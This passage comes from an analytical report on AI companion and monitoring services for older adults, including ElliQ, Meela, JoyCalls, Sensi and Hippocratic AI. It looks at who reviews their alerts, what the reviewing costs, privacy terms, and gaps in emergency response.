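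The company also compares its agents with human clinicians, who in Mukherjee and colleagues' figures gave correct advice 81% of the time on equivalent tasks, though most of their errors were harmless. *Polaris* (2024), the first paper on the system, describes one such comparison, in which nurses played the patients and other nurses made calls with the same background information and goals as the AI. The participants were told to expect calls from an AI, which may have affected their ratings. The comparison also covers a single call, whereas a nurse who has known a patient for years may notice that he sounds unlike himself.

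For one task, filling in forms, the company had people check a random 2.5% of all real calls. About one call in 200 contained at least one mistake. At this scale, random checks could also find missed emergencies, which they could rarely do in the much smaller hypothetical service described at the start. If one call in 10,000 contained a missed emergency, checking 2.5% of a million calls would find two or three.

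Studies of older patients mostly measure whether they stay on the line and like the call. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, by Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, analysed 4,415 calls with 4,189 patients whose average age was 72. Most of its authors work for Hippocratic AI. Calls in which the agent referred to earlier conversations lasted longer, but patients did not rate them more highly.

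The agent asked for ratings at the end of completed calls, so only 1,919 calls (43%) have one, and people who hung up early gave no opinion. Some of them may have been bored, but others may have felt too ill to talk, like the CareCall user with a hernia. The study did not measure patients' health. This matters because Tele-HF also gave doctors regular information about their patients, and it made no difference to deaths or readmissions.

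### How clinicians deal with alerts

In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) blame Tele-HF's failure on alarm fatigue, arguing that alerts overwhelmed the clinicians. They work for AnsibleHealth, a remote-monitoring company. The trial produced 29,163 alerts, an average of 35 per patient, across 33 practices with an average of 25 monitored patients each. Even if all 25 had taken part at the same time, a practice would have received about seven alerts per working day. Larger practices received more, but the number seems manageable for most of them. Chaudhry and colleagues report that cardiologists reviewed the alerts and made deliberate decisions, although these were not recorded systematically. Alarm fatigue may have contributed to the result, but nobody measured it.

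Other evidence shows more clearly that clinicians do not act on many alerts. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode between 38% and 60% of alerts. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that clinicians respond to only about 60% of alerts for high blood pressure.

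Data from van Steenkiste and colleagues suggest that passing over an alert is often the right decision. They studied 174 people who measured their blood pressure at home for a hospital in Rotterdam. In a year, readings and missed measurements triggered 17,293 alerts. Software handled 79% of them, mostly reminders about late measurements. Nurses handled the rest, with each patient's alerts for the day grouped into one task. In 77% of these tasks, the nurse only closed the alert and updated the record. In 7%, the patient's treatment changed.

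About 15% of the patients caused more than half of the alerts that reached nurses. The researchers calculated that raising the alert limits by 10 points for the upper blood-pressure figure and 5 for the lower would halve the number of simple alerts and save about 100 nurse hours a year. They assumed that an alert had no clinical value if it led to no clinical action. That is reasonable for one slightly high reading, but less so for a run of them, which might reveal a trend.

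False alerts are also common with implanted devices, even though these don't have to interpret speech. In *Large Controlled Observational Study on Remote Monitoring of Pacemakers*, 42% of pacemaker alerts and 27% of defibrillator alerts were false. Nurses dealt with 80% of all alerts before they reached a doctor. This leaves doctors with fewer alerts to handle but moves the risk of alarm fatigue to the nurses.

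Kim and colleagues tested whether an AI system could do this sorting. The system used Anthropic's Claude to look up each patient's history and then rate the urgency of a blood-pressure, oxygen or weight reading. The patients' average age was 70. Six doctors and nurse practitioners also rated the readings, with three rating each one. The system identified 23 of the 24 readings that the majority of these clinicians rated as emergencies. Individual clinicians identified only 60% of the emergencies, as judged by their colleagues.

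This result is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will notice what the software misses. However, the study is limited because the clinicians worked from prepared summaries of past cases, few of the cases were emergencies, and the study judged correctness by other clinicians' opinions rather than by what later happened to the patients.

The software flagged 144 of 467 readings as needing contact within a day, and a majority of the clinicians agreed on 92 of them (64%). Only 4% of flags were correct in the hypothetical companion service, where urgent needs were much rarer. Among these very ill patients, more than a fifth of readings needed action.

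Kim and colleagues compared the software with clinicians working separately, so their study couldn't measure automation bias. Two doctors later re-examined the 17 cases in which the software had rated a reading much more urgent than the majority of clinicians did. Judging separately, one doctor agreed with the software in 88% of these cases and the other in 94%. After discussion, they agreed with it in all 17. Automation bias may have influenced these judgments if the doctors knew which rating came from the software. A test for this bias would show clinicians the same cases with and without the software's rating, and include some wrong ratings.

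One safeguard is to have staff review what the software passed as normal. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery*, clinicians reviewed all of the roughly 2,400 short heart recordings that 35 patients made at home over 30 days. They found that the software had missed no cases of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and they overruled two of its alerts. Six clinicians shared this work, which would be hard to sustain for thousands of patients.

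### How many patients a nurse can look after

Caseloads vary widely with what the nurse has to do. TIM-HF2 recruited its 765 monitored patients over 45 months and followed each for about a year, so the centre probably looked after about 200 at a time. That is about 40 patients per nurse and 50 per doctor, not counting the doctors on call at night.

In Rotterdam, van Steenkiste and colleagues estimated that nurses spent 6.2 minutes per patient per month, assuming five minutes for an administrative task and ten for a call or message. This figure spreads the work over 12 months, but the average patient took part for only about seven, so the estimate is about 11 minutes per month of participation. At that rate, a nurse working a 35-hour week could cover roughly 800 patients if she did nothing else, though only during office hours, as in Rotterdam.

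Patients with implanted devices needed even less nurse time, about 15 minutes each per year. Nurses spent nearly half of that entering data into records and communicating with patients. The hospitals' record systems did not connect to the manufacturers' websites, so staff had to copy the information by hand.

Monitoring can add to nurses' work without reducing anyone else's. *Use of Home Telemonitoring to Support Multidisciplinary Care of Heart Failure Patients* reports that monitored patients in a Finnish trial used more nurse time, with no clear difference in days in hospital for heart failure. Technical faults accounted for little of the extra time. Some programmes set aside time for the work in advance. In *Telemonitored standardized titration for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction*, nurses had 30 minutes a day to watch the data and answer urgent messages, plus three hours a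 week for administration and less urgent questions.

### Who pays for the reviewing

Public research money paid for both heart-failure trials, and Tele-HF also paid practices to take part. Outside a trial, a service like this needs permanent funding. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research found TIM-HF2's results persuasive but expected a similar service to be expensive (*Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*). Kim and colleagues note that TIM-HF2's benefits disappeared within a year of the monitoring ending, so a health service would have to keep paying for the monitoring to maintain them.

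Germany has made monitoring a standard benefit for some heart-failure patients. Statutory health insurance, which covers about 87% of residents, pays for it, as do private insurers. Spethmann and colleagues estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 people qualify. The statutory scheme requires patients to have a weakened heart and either an implanted device or a hospital stay for heart failure in the past year.

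The service that insurers pay for is less intensive than the one in the TIM-HF2 trial, which had a doctor available day and night. A centre has to review data only five days a week, or daily for severely ill patients. It must process an alert within 24 hours and has up to 48 hours to tell the patient's own doctor that treatment may need to change. Nobody yet knows how much of the benefit remains with slower cover, although a registry study, TIM-HF4, was due to start following patients in routine care in 2025.

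AI lowers the cost of sorting alerts much more than the cost of answering them. Kim and colleagues' system rated a reading in about a minute and a half for 34 cents, but it marked 144 readings as needing contact, and a clinician still has to phone those patients. The health system or health plan that buys voice-agent calls presumably also pays the nurses who take the transfers.

The German rules cover monitoring of a diagnosed illness, with a prescribed set of measurements and a named doctor. A lonely woman of 80 with a healthy heart would not qualify. If her companion raises an alert because she has stopped eating, her council, her care home or her family has to pay someone to read it.

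## ElliQ: a companion robot supplied by public agencies

Public agencies in several American states already supply AI companions to older people who have no particular illness for a clinic to monitor. They often choose ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* lists New York, Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin and Washington among the states whose agencies provide it free. Private customers pay about $250 to enrol and at least $40 a month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Forget Gen Z*).

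ElliQ looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head and no face, and stands beside a touchscreen. When its sensors detect that the user is nearby, it may start a conversation by asking how she slept, suggesting some stretches or reminding her to take her tablets. Intuition Robotics designed it for people aged 60 and over who spend most of the day alone, but not for those with severe cognitive impairment. In Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), *Negotiating independence*, the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, says that the best health-care providers take pride in contacting patients once a month, and that ElliQ contacts its users 45 times a day.

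### What leaves the home

Users tell ElliQ personal things. Georgeann Krell, 78, told CBS News that she talks to it about losing her husband in 2025. Skuler believes people come to see the robot as something between a therapist and a spouse, and tell it about health problems they would hesitate to mention to a doctor. These disclosures help with oversight only if they reach a person.

A user can ask ElliQ to call or message someone on her contact list. If she asks for help, ElliQ can notify her primary contact, usually a relative. With her explicit consent, it also notifies that person when she says she is in pain or feels unwell.

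Relatives have had an app since about 2022. The company added more monitoring to it in January 2025, according to Telecare Aware's *AI-powered senior companions hit the tabletops at CES*. Relatives can set goals, such as more exercise, which ElliQ encourages during the day. They also receive updates when the software detects a significant change in health or behaviour.

Skuler compares the more extensive reports for care teams, announced in January 2026, to the "check engine light" in a car. The software tracks sleep, mood and daily activity, and can alert clinicians and family if it detects a gradual change. It also estimates how well the user manages tasks such as shopping, partly from ordinary conversation about a trip to the market. The company says these scores can go to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, or to long-term care providers. Care programmes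 use such assessments to decide how much help someone gets, so a user who agrees to share her scores needs to know that a chat about groceries may affect those scores.

| What leaves the home | Who receives it | What triggers it | The user's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call or message | Any contact she has added | Her request | She starts each one |
| Request for help | Primary contact | Her request | She names the contact |
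| Report of pain or feeling unwell | Primary contact | What she tells ElliQ | Explicit consent |
| Caregiver app updates | Relatives and other carers | A significant change detected by software | Sharing on her instruction |
| "Check engine light" | Clinicians and family | Gradual changes in sleep, mood or activity | Permission for health monitoring |

All but the first of these can work as an alert. The last two don't depend on the user asking for help, so they could draw attention to someone who would never complain. Neither Oitzman and Demaitre nor Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reports how often the "check engine light" is right or how many alerts a clinician should expect. A clinic would need both numbers before accepting the reports, since clinicians already ignore many of the alerts they get.

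The user's control also has exceptions. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy*, updated in June 2025, allows the company to share personal information in an emergency, with or without telling the user, but does not oblige it to do so. The company may also give relatives, or other people the user has named as contacts, health information relevant to their part in the user's care without asking again. The support page describes the company as compliant with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, but according to the policy, HIPAA does not apply to ElliQ and the company makes its best reasonable efforts to follow the rules anyway.

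If a user links ElliQ to a doctor or social worker, Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* make the user responsible for continuously checking that the information the professional receives is correct. This is hard to do because the user can't see the doctor's screen.

### Why the user decides

*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the user is given so much control. The preprint, from the Hastings Center for Bioethics, an American research institute, examines how the company wrote its ethical guidance for designing ElliQ. Skuler and another employee are among the seven authors, and the study is a close reading of the company's own documents. It therefore explains the designers' intentions well but can't show whether the robot works as they intended.

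The company's founder drafted the first principles in 2016, before there was a product, and the team revised them as problems came up. One problem was whether a daughter who pays for the robot should have a right to know what her mother tells it. The team discussed this as a question of the AI's loyalty and decided that the mother should control her own data. They preferred a written code to an internal "ethics police" that would have to approve every feature.

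For the same reason, relatives can propose a goal through the app, but ElliQ promotes it only if the user agrees. Medication instructions and appointment reminders are an exception, because they are set by health professionals whom the user has connected to the robot. ElliQ also limits how often it approaches the user each day, so that she doesn't become dependent on it. It is supposed to avoid mentioning her medicines in front of guests.

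Berlinger and colleagues distinguish a companion from a surveillance device and want any health monitoring to require the user's permission. This has a practical advantage as well as a moral one, because a woman who suspects that every complaint goes straight to her son may stop complaining, and then her problems will go undetected. But requiring permission also lets people opt out of help they need. Someone who hides her falls because she is afraid of a nursing home has a strong reason to refuse, as does someone whose depression has made her withdraw from her family. If they refuse, they may mention these problems to the robot without anyone being alerted.

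When it delivers the robot, an agency could reduce this problem by asking separately about routine updates and emergencies. Many people would want their daughter to know about chest pain but not about how they slept.

The current code has six principles, covering honesty about being a machine, the user's wellbeing, a ban on selling them extra products, support for human relationships, control of data, and dignity. None specifies what should happen in an emergency or who should respond, but the first requires the AI to be open about what it can't do. If ElliQ follows it, a user who reports chest pain should at least hear immediately that the robot can't call an ambulance.

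### If the user reports chest pain

On its support page, the company describes ElliQ as "currently not an emergency device" and tells users to call 911 in an emergency. Under the terms, last updated in November 2023, ElliQ gives no access to emergency services, and users should have a telephone or some other way to reach them. The company also disclaims liability for any loss arising from the service.

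If the user has consented, ElliQ can tell her primary contact, such as her daughter, that she is in pain. The support page gives no separate procedure for chest pain, so it isn't clear whether the daughter would get a more urgent message than she would for a sore knee. She then has to notice the message, ring her mother, decide whether the pain is serious and call 911. The support page describes no second contact or operator to take over if the daughter's phone is off.

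According to Intuition Robotics, ElliQ listens only for its name when idle, so a user who has fallen has to say the name before asking for help. When ElliQ starts a conversation, it listens for a few seconds and turns off its microphones if nobody replies. At night it stays silent unless the user calls it. SK Telecom's smart speaker also needs a wake word, but it connects calls for help to an operator day and night.

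A user's silence is hard to interpret, because healthy users ignore the robot too. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old in Beacon, New York, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he sometimes has to tell ElliQ to leave him alone for a while. One unanswered greeting therefore means little, but a whole day without a reply from someone who normally talks to ElliQ dozens of times a day would be worth a phone call. The "check engine light" might detect such a change, but the company's public descriptions give no time limit for doing so.

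### If the user mentions suicide

Oitzman and Demaitre describe three layers of safeguards in ElliQ. The first is the protections built into the commercial language models it uses. The second is the company's own software, which intercepts medical advice and checks for sensitive subjects, including mental-health crises. When necessary, the software replaces the model's reply with scripted resources that lawyers have approved. The third is a set of fixed rules that keep ElliQ in character as a supportive machine.

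A script is safer than a language model's improvised reply, and it may well include the number of a crisis line. But the user still has to call that number, and Oitzman and Demaitre mention no alert to a relative or clinician at this point. Hippocratic AI's telephone agents can connect a patient to a crisis line during the call.

Fierce Healthcare reports that ElliQ can also give users two short questionnaires, the PHQ-2 for depression and the GAD-2 for anxiety. The PHQ-2 has two questions, on how often in the past two weeks the person has felt down or taken little pleasure in things, and neither is about suicide. A high score is a reason for a clinician to ask more, so its value depends on how soon a clinician sees it. Someone who tells ElliQ at night that she doesn't want to wake up needs a faster response than a screening report can provide.

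### The complaint about emergencies

The Senior List's *ElliQ Review* criticised the robot for having no monitoring centre and no way to call 911, although it cost more than most medical alert systems. When the reviewer told ElliQ about a sore back, as the manual suggested, it logged the remark and apologised.

The review seems to predate the language models the company added in 2024, and parts of it are out of date. ElliQ now converses much better, and relatives and clinicians get updates that give them a chance to act on a complaint like the sore back. The main criticism was still correct in March 2026, when the company told users on its support page to call 911 themselves.

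Not everyone involved has understood this limit. The Daily World's *AI companions still available*, a local newspaper's report on a trial in Washington State, says ElliQ makes "non-emergency 911 calls", which contradicts the company's terms. If participants believed this, they might waste time asking the robot for an ambulance.

A pendant alarm fills much of the gap. Washington's Medicaid programme pays for one if a client lives alone, or spends long parts of the day alone without a regular carer, and needs it to get help in an emergency. *Community First Choice (CFC)*, a manual from the state's Department of Social and Health Services, requires the button to signal a response centre staffed by trained professionals. The alarm must also keep working in a power cut. ElliQ needs mains power and Wi-Fi, and after a power cut someone has to press a button on its base to restart it.

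Users may still tell ElliQ about problems that few people would press a pendant for, such as several days of breathlessness, so a person who lives alone is better protected with both.

### New York's 900 robots

New York's Office for the Aging became the company's first state partner in 2022 and planned to place about 800 robots. More than 830 case managers, who arrange services for older people, were to help nominate users, according to Telecare Aware. By August 2026 the state had placed 900, and about 300 people were waiting for one.

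The office has publicised the programme mainly through its effect on loneliness. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reports a 95% reduction, from a pilot that the office ran with the company. But Telecare Aware, citing the company, gives the figure as the share of users whose loneliness ElliQ reduced, among those who successfully engage with it. People who don't use the robot may therefore not be counted. The figure also doesn't measure oversight, because a user can feel less lonely whether or not anyone reads her alerts.

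It is less clear what information leaves these 900 homes. Greg Olsen, who directs the office, told CBS News that it makes sure its partners collect no personal or medical information. Yet the company's general privacy policy allows it to collect diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. The state may have negotiated stricter terms for its own users. If its robots collect no medical information, they can't produce the new health reports, and a case manager would hear about a user's breathlessness only if the user told someone.

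The office can send health and emergency messages to users through the device. For example, it could warn hundreds of people about a heatwave at once, but it would still need staff to handle any replies.

Neither CBS News nor Telecare Aware names anyone at the office, the county agencies or the company who reviews alerts from users. They also don't give a response time or explain how the state would pay for the staff. The contract between the state and the company may include these details.

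A rough calculation shows how sending alerts to a central desk would differ from sending them to case managers. At 45 exchanges a day each, 900 ElliQ users would have about 40,000 exchanges a day. If one in 1,000 raised an alert (an invented rate), there would be about 40 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take ten hours a day, enough work for two full-time reviewers. If the alerts went to the 830 case managers instead, each would get one about every three weeks. This would add little to their workload, but few would see enough alerts to become good at judging them, and most would have no colleague to cover for them during holidays. A central desk would gain experience faster and could also cover nights and weekends, with the extra cost of keeping somebody on duty.

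### Washington's Medicaid programme

Washington began with 20 robots in Grays Harbor and Pacific, two rural counties on its coast. The Olympic Area Agency on Aging, the local body for older people's services, ran the pilot. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) reports that participants got the robot free for a year. Fire departments were also involved, according to The Daily World's *Robot could improve health in aging population*, and the organisers hoped the robots might reduce the strain on emergency services.

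In March 2026 the company announced that Medicaid would pay for ElliQ throughout the state. The offer has no cap on numbers and covers people who receive care at home under either Community First Choice or Roads to Community Living, which helps people move out of nursing homes and hospitals. Skuler called it the first time Medicaid had fully reimbursed a social robot anywhere in the country. If he is right, New York's Medicaid programme was not fully reimbursing ElliQ at that point, and New York's robots came through the Office for the Aging.

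Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) promotes the robot as a way to ease the strain caused by a shortage of carers. It says carers can monitor how the user engages with the robot and receive updates through the app. Clients include adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities, some of whom may need help understanding what they are agreeing to share.

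A client needs a case manager to get the robot. Washington State DSHS's *Roads to Community Living*, a manual chapter from July 2025, sets out the case manager's part:

1. Complete a referral form on the company's website, which produces a confirmation email.
2. Record the service in the client's care plan.
3. Authorise payment, entering the rate and how often the state will pay it.
4. Send the client a formal notice of the decision, with information about the right to appeal.

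These steps cover placing the robot in the home and paying the company. The manual's section on the robot does not name anyone to review alerts, and it sets no hours of cover or response time. It provides a billing code for the device but no payment for time spent reading what it reports. Apart from any duty under state law to report abuse, the section does not require a case manager to look at the robot's information.

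This may be because the state bought ElliQ for another purpose. The section describes a device that offers suggestions and reminders for daily tasks, health-related activities and getting out into the community, and nobody needs to review a reminder to drink water. But about six months after the date of the manual chapter, the company announced the "check engine light". A client who hears that her robot can alert clinicians may reasonably assume that the state has arranged for a clinician to receive the alert.

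The company's publicity could reinforce that assumption. On *Meet ElliQ*, a web page for Washington case managers, Intuition Robotics promises clients "24/7 support" with everyday and health-related tasks. In *Helping your clients stay healthy at home with ElliQ* (2026), a brochure for the same readers, it describes the ElliQ team as "always available" to case managers and clients. The robot may be on all day and night, but the company's customer service team works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Eastern time (6 a.m. to 2 p.m. in Washington State), Monday to Friday. Case managers can also email a programme manager at the company, who is listed as handling orders, authorisations and demonstrations.

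When the state buys pendant alarms, its rules already require a staffed response centre and installation within five business days. Similar rules for ElliQ could name the person who receives each kind of alert, set a time limit and name a backup in case that person doesn't answer. The state would then have to pay for the staff time, either through the company's fee or by giving case managers smaller caseloads.

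Berlinger and colleagues note that government agencies reviewed ElliQ before running pilots, whereas a product sold directly to consumers is unlikely to go through such a review. A family that orders the robot online has to accept the standard terms, but an agency that buys hundreds can ask for a test in which a volunteer reports chest pain to the robot at ten on a Saturday night, to see who calls back.

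The answer matters most for clients who have no relative to name as their primary contact. Intuition Robotics promised easier communication between clients and their case managers in *O3A Project Brings ElliQ Companion Robots to Older Adults*, its announcement of the Washington pilot. A client without family might therefore choose her case manager, who may well be off duty on a Saturday night.

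## Meela, JoyCalls and Sensi: alerts to care homes, families and home-care agencies

Three commercial services in the United States send alerts to people with a closer interest in the user than a state case manager has. Meela and JoyCalls are companions that talk by telephone. Meela alerts care home staff, and JoyCalls alerts the family. Sensi is a set of microphones in the home, not a companion, but it raises the same oversight problems because the home-care agencies that install it have to review what it picks up.

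| | Meela | JoyCalls | Sensi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software hears | Telephone conversations | Telephone conversations | Sounds and speech in the home, day and night |
| Who gets the alert | Care-home staff | Relatives | The home-care agency, and sometimes relatives |
| Who can reach the person soonest | Staff in the building | A relative who lives nearby, or an ambulance if the user rings for one | A carer, if one is on shift |

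### Meela: staff in the building

RiverSpring Living, a care provider in the Bronx, was piloting Meela by September 2025 (Powell, 2025, *AI companion helps older adults combat loneliness*). Nearly 70 residents were taking part, according to CBS News' *AI companion helps Bronx senior living facility residents combat loneliness*. One of them, 83-year-old Marvin Marcus, talked to Meela about three times a week, mostly about sport and music.

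RiverSpring's medical director, Zachary Palace, gets bullet points from the conversations so he can watch for physical or emotional problems. Meela also shows alerts on a dashboard, and enrolled staff follow them up and decide what to do, according to *Meela Delivers Companionship and AI-Powered Conversation to America’s Seniors*, a page from Bain Capital Ventures, one of the company's investors.

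A doctor who knows the residents is a good reviewer. He may connect a remark about dizziness with a pill the resident started taking last week, which a relative probably wouldn't. But he sees only the software's bullet-point summary, which leaves out a slurred word or a long pause, while CareCall's reviewers in South Korea can play the recording.

One doctor would also struggle to keep reading everything. If all 70 residents talked to Meela as often as Marcus does, there would be 210 sets of bullet points a week, which would take three and a half hours to read at a minute each. RiverSpring serves more than 22,000 people a day, many of them in their own homes. If they all used Meela that often, the reading would take 1,100 hours a week, or the work of 31 full-time staff. A wider service would therefore have to rely on the dashboard alerts and trust the software not to miss much.

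Meela's founder, Josh Sach, told CBS News that the software doesn't give legal, financial or medical advice because the company wants to leave those to humans. That is sensible, but if a resident mentions a tight chest, a human needs to hear about it quickly. Alzheimer's Weekly's *AI Phone-Friend Eases Loneliness of Alzheimer’s & Dementia* warns that Meela can't respond to emergencies and is not a medical alert system.

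How much this matters depends on where in RiverSpring the resident lives. A resident in a skilled nursing unit can press a call button and a nurse will come, but one in independent living has her own flat and may see no staff until morning. A night nurse could respond to an alert from the flat only if the nurse is enrolled and has the dashboard open. If the enrolled staff are social workers who go home at five, the night staff won't see the alert.

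RiverSpring also took part in *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025), a small study of an AI telephone companion. The researchers approached 33 residents, most of them in skilled nursing or assisted living, and 28 enrolled. Of these, 23 completed assessments at both the beginning and end of the four weeks. LeadingAge reports that depression and anxiety scores fell, and describes the results as preliminary. Palace told CBS News that the reductions were statistically significant.

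The study gives some evidence that residents will use such a service, since most of those approached agreed to take part. It is much weaker evidence that the calls improved anyone's mood. Five of the 28 didn't complete both assessments, and if those five felt worse, the average for the other 23 would overstate the improvement. Some residents may also have joined at a low point and felt better a month later anyway. Mood scores can't show whether staff received the right alerts or acted on them, and the study was far too small to test how the service handles emergencies.

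### JoyCalls: a text message to the family

JoyCalls rings older people on an ordinary mobile or landline, following a routine that the family sets up. The Californian company ONSCREEN announced it in *SoCal Seniors Get New ‘Joy Calls’ Service Free* (2025). According to GamesBeat's *Joy Calls launches nationwide as AI phone companion for seniors*, the free plan at the national launch allowed one call a day of up to three minutes, and a $29.99 monthly plan allowed up to five calls a day of up to 20 minutes each.

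After each call, relatives get a summary by text message. Tara Rocha, who uses the service with two family members, also receives a transcript of every conversation and a notice when a call goes unanswered, according to BridgingApps' *When Disabled Family Members Live Alone*. A three-minute call produces perhaps 450 words, which a relative could easily read. Five 20-minute calls a day could produce around 15,000 words, and few relatives would read that much every day. They would have to rely on the summaries and, like professional reviewers, might come to accept them without checking.

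If the user mentions a problem such as chest pain or a fall, the software tells her to ring 911 and immediately alerts her family, according to sponsored content from the television station Fox 17. The advertiser gives no figures for how often the software recognises such remarks. If this works, it is better than alerting only the family, because the user hears at once that she should get help. She also has a working telephone in her hand, which an ElliQ user may not. But she still has to end the call, dial and explain what is wrong, and a stroke could make any of those impossible.

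Less urgent alerts depend on thresholds. ONSCREEN also sells a version of its companion, Joy, that works on a screen, and *Mobile AI Check-In results powered by Joy*, the company's guide to the app for relatives, explains these alerts. Joy asks users to rate their pain and happiness from 1 to 10. Once someone has turned notifications on in the settings, relatives by default get one if pain is above five, happiness is below five, or the user hasn't taken her medicine.

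A woman who rates her arthritis pain at six every day would set off 365 pain alerts a year. Her son could raise the threshold to seven, but then he would get no alert about a new pain in her side that she also rated at six. Mild chest pressure that she rated at four would not trigger the pain alert at either setting. A nurse would ask where the pain is and whether it is new, and those answers matter more than the number.

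According to the guide, relatives should judge how urgent the alert is, contact the older person, and then decide whether to visit or ring a health professional. One relative therefore both reviews the alert and responds to it, usually with no training and no colleague to take over. ONSCREEN needs no staff time for this, which helps explain how it can offer a daily call for free.

Notices about missed calls can also wear relatives out. When Rocha's family signed up an ageing parent, he didn't answer because he didn't recognise the number. Saving the number in his phone under a name he knows is an easy fix. Otherwise, his family would get a notice every day and soon start ignoring them, even on a day when he had fallen.

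### When the relative is asleep, estranged or the cause

A family can schedule JoyCalls for hours when someone is awake to read the alerts, but BridgingApps says users can also ring Joy whenever they like. If a user rings at three in the morning to say her chest hurts, her daughter's phone may be on silent. Getting help then depends on the user following the advice to ring 911.

Maryland runs a free daily call for older residents. If the participant doesn't answer, the service tries an alternate contact, and if that fails too, the contractor notifies the local non-emergency service, according to the Maryland Department of Aging's *Maryland Senior Call Check Terms of Agreement*. The state doesn't guarantee that the police will then check on the participant. The terms also seem to count a voicemail left for the alternate contact as a successful attempt, so the process could end with a message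 that nobody has heard.

AloneAssist (2026), a daily call service that costs $14.99 a month, sends its summary to siblings and neighbours at the same time. If each of three people independently has a 60% chance of seeing a message within an hour, there is about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) that at least one of them will. But all three are likely to be asleep at three in the morning, and during the day each may assume that another has already rung the user. A family can avoid the second problem by agreeing that whoever rings first tells the others. The neighbour, who may have a key, is probably the most useful person on the list, but she will also read private details about the user's health and family quarrels.

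Software can detect an unanswered phone more easily than an estrangement. A contact can stay on an account long after a divorce or a row over money, and may delete the messages. GamesBeat reports that people can also sign themselves up for JoyCalls. This suits someone with no close family, but it is unclear who would receive her alerts. Every few months, a service could ask the user, rather than the relative who pays, whether the contact is still the right one.

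Sometimes the relative who receives the summaries is the abuser. Pennic (2013), in *Startup Gerijoy's Virtual Elder Care Companion Saves Senior from Abuse*, noted that most elder abuse happens in the family home, and reported a case in which an outside listener from GeriJoy, now care.coach, noticed abuse. If a mother tells Joy that her son shouts at her and has taken her bank card, and her son receives the summaries, he may read the complaint within minutes and could then punish her or cancel the service. On the screen-based version of Joy, relatives can also exclude subjects from conversation, according to ONSCREEN's *Companion Tab*. The feature is probably meant to keep politics out of the chat, but a son could use it to steer the chat away from money.

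Software could withhold any complaint about a contact from that contact and send it to someone outside the family, but it would make serious mistakes. People with dementia sometimes accuse relatives of stealing things they have mislaid themselves, and a report to the authorities could damage the only relationship that keeps someone at home. Such a case needs a trained person to talk to the older person alone, and a service that relies on relatives has nobody to do it. ONSCREEN does offer care organisations a dashboard of trends in mood and conversation, though, so a user who gets JoyCalls through one of them may have a reviewer who isn't family.

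### Sensi: microphones that report to an agency

A home-care agency sends paid carers to help people wash, dress and eat. Home Halo (2026), an agency operating in seven American states, puts three of Sensi's audio devices in each participating home at no charge to clients. The software monitors the audio for calls for help, sounds of distress and other signs of an emergency, and alerts the agency's care team in real time.

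Sensi says its devices are in hundreds of thousands of homes and can detect more than 100 kinds of event or change, from falls to medication errors. In *Sensi.AI Launches Unified Agentic Operating System Fueled by Care Intelligence* (2026), the company also says its system can warn of a possible urinary infection or pneumonia before either becomes a crisis. Alerts can go to relatives as well as the agency, and doctors and families can receive summaries of longer-term trends.

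The agency is therefore the main reviewer, and in a small agency that may mean the owner. Bob Nations, who runs an agency in Napa, California, received an alert about a client one Sunday. He rang the carer in the house, who said everything was fine, but he told the carer to knock on the door of the client's adult daughter anyway. The daughter, who is also elderly, was having a seizure. The company tells this story in *Sensi Launches "Project Uplift" To Recognize America's Home Care Agencies* (2026).

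Sensi naturally picked a case that ended well. But the alert would have achieved nothing if Nations had accepted the first answer. A reviewer who had already dealt with five false alarms that afternoon might have accepted it. The carer had presumably checked on the client, who was not the person in trouble, so she wasn't careless.

An agency's office is open for about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so if alerts arrive evenly, about three quarters come when it is closed. Suppose an agency with 300 clients gets one alert per client every two weeks (an invented rate). That makes about 21 alerts a day, 16 of them outside office hours. An owner can handle those alerts herself for a while, but she will eventually want an on-call rota or a monitoring centre.

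Many clients also have no carer in the house when an alert arrives. Sensi reports that the older people in its data are at home alone 91% of the time. The company now offers a version called Solo Care for people who don't yet have a carer, and describes it as a new market for agencies. When something happens to one of these clients, the agency can only ring the client or a relative, send someone, or call an ambulance. Home Halo's care is non-medical, so its staff would also need a doctor or nurse to confirm a suspected infection.

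Sensi also says that 80% of calls for help go unaddressed. The company presents this as a reason to buy its product, but it can count these calls only because its devices picked them up. If they happened in homes where agencies were already receiving alerts, the figure would mean that most alerts about calls for help led to nothing. Sensi may instead have counted calls that it recorded but didn't pass on, or calls that nobody in the house answered at the time. Buyers should ask Sensi which calls the figure covers.

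The agency also has a financial interest in what the microphones pick up, because it sells hours of care. Home Halo expects the technology to bring in more referrals and to help families understand when someone needs additional care. Often the client will need more help, and the recording may be the best evidence of it. But if the agency tells a family that Dad is getting up four times a night and should have a night carer, the family can't easily tell whether a neutral reviewer would agree.

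The evidence that clients benefit comes mainly from Sensi and its customers. One agency founder credits Sensi with a 30% drop in hospitalisations. The company's announcement, *Sensi.AI Expands Care Intelligence Platform to Senior Living Communities* (2026), gives an average drop of 22% for its customers. Agencies that buy monitoring may be better run than others, so neither figure shows how much the microphones reduced hospitalisations. Tennessee's Medicaid programme is funding a pilot with more than 500 of the devices. The pilot could produce much better evidence if it compares these homes with similar ones on a waiting list.

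### The near-fall in the transcript

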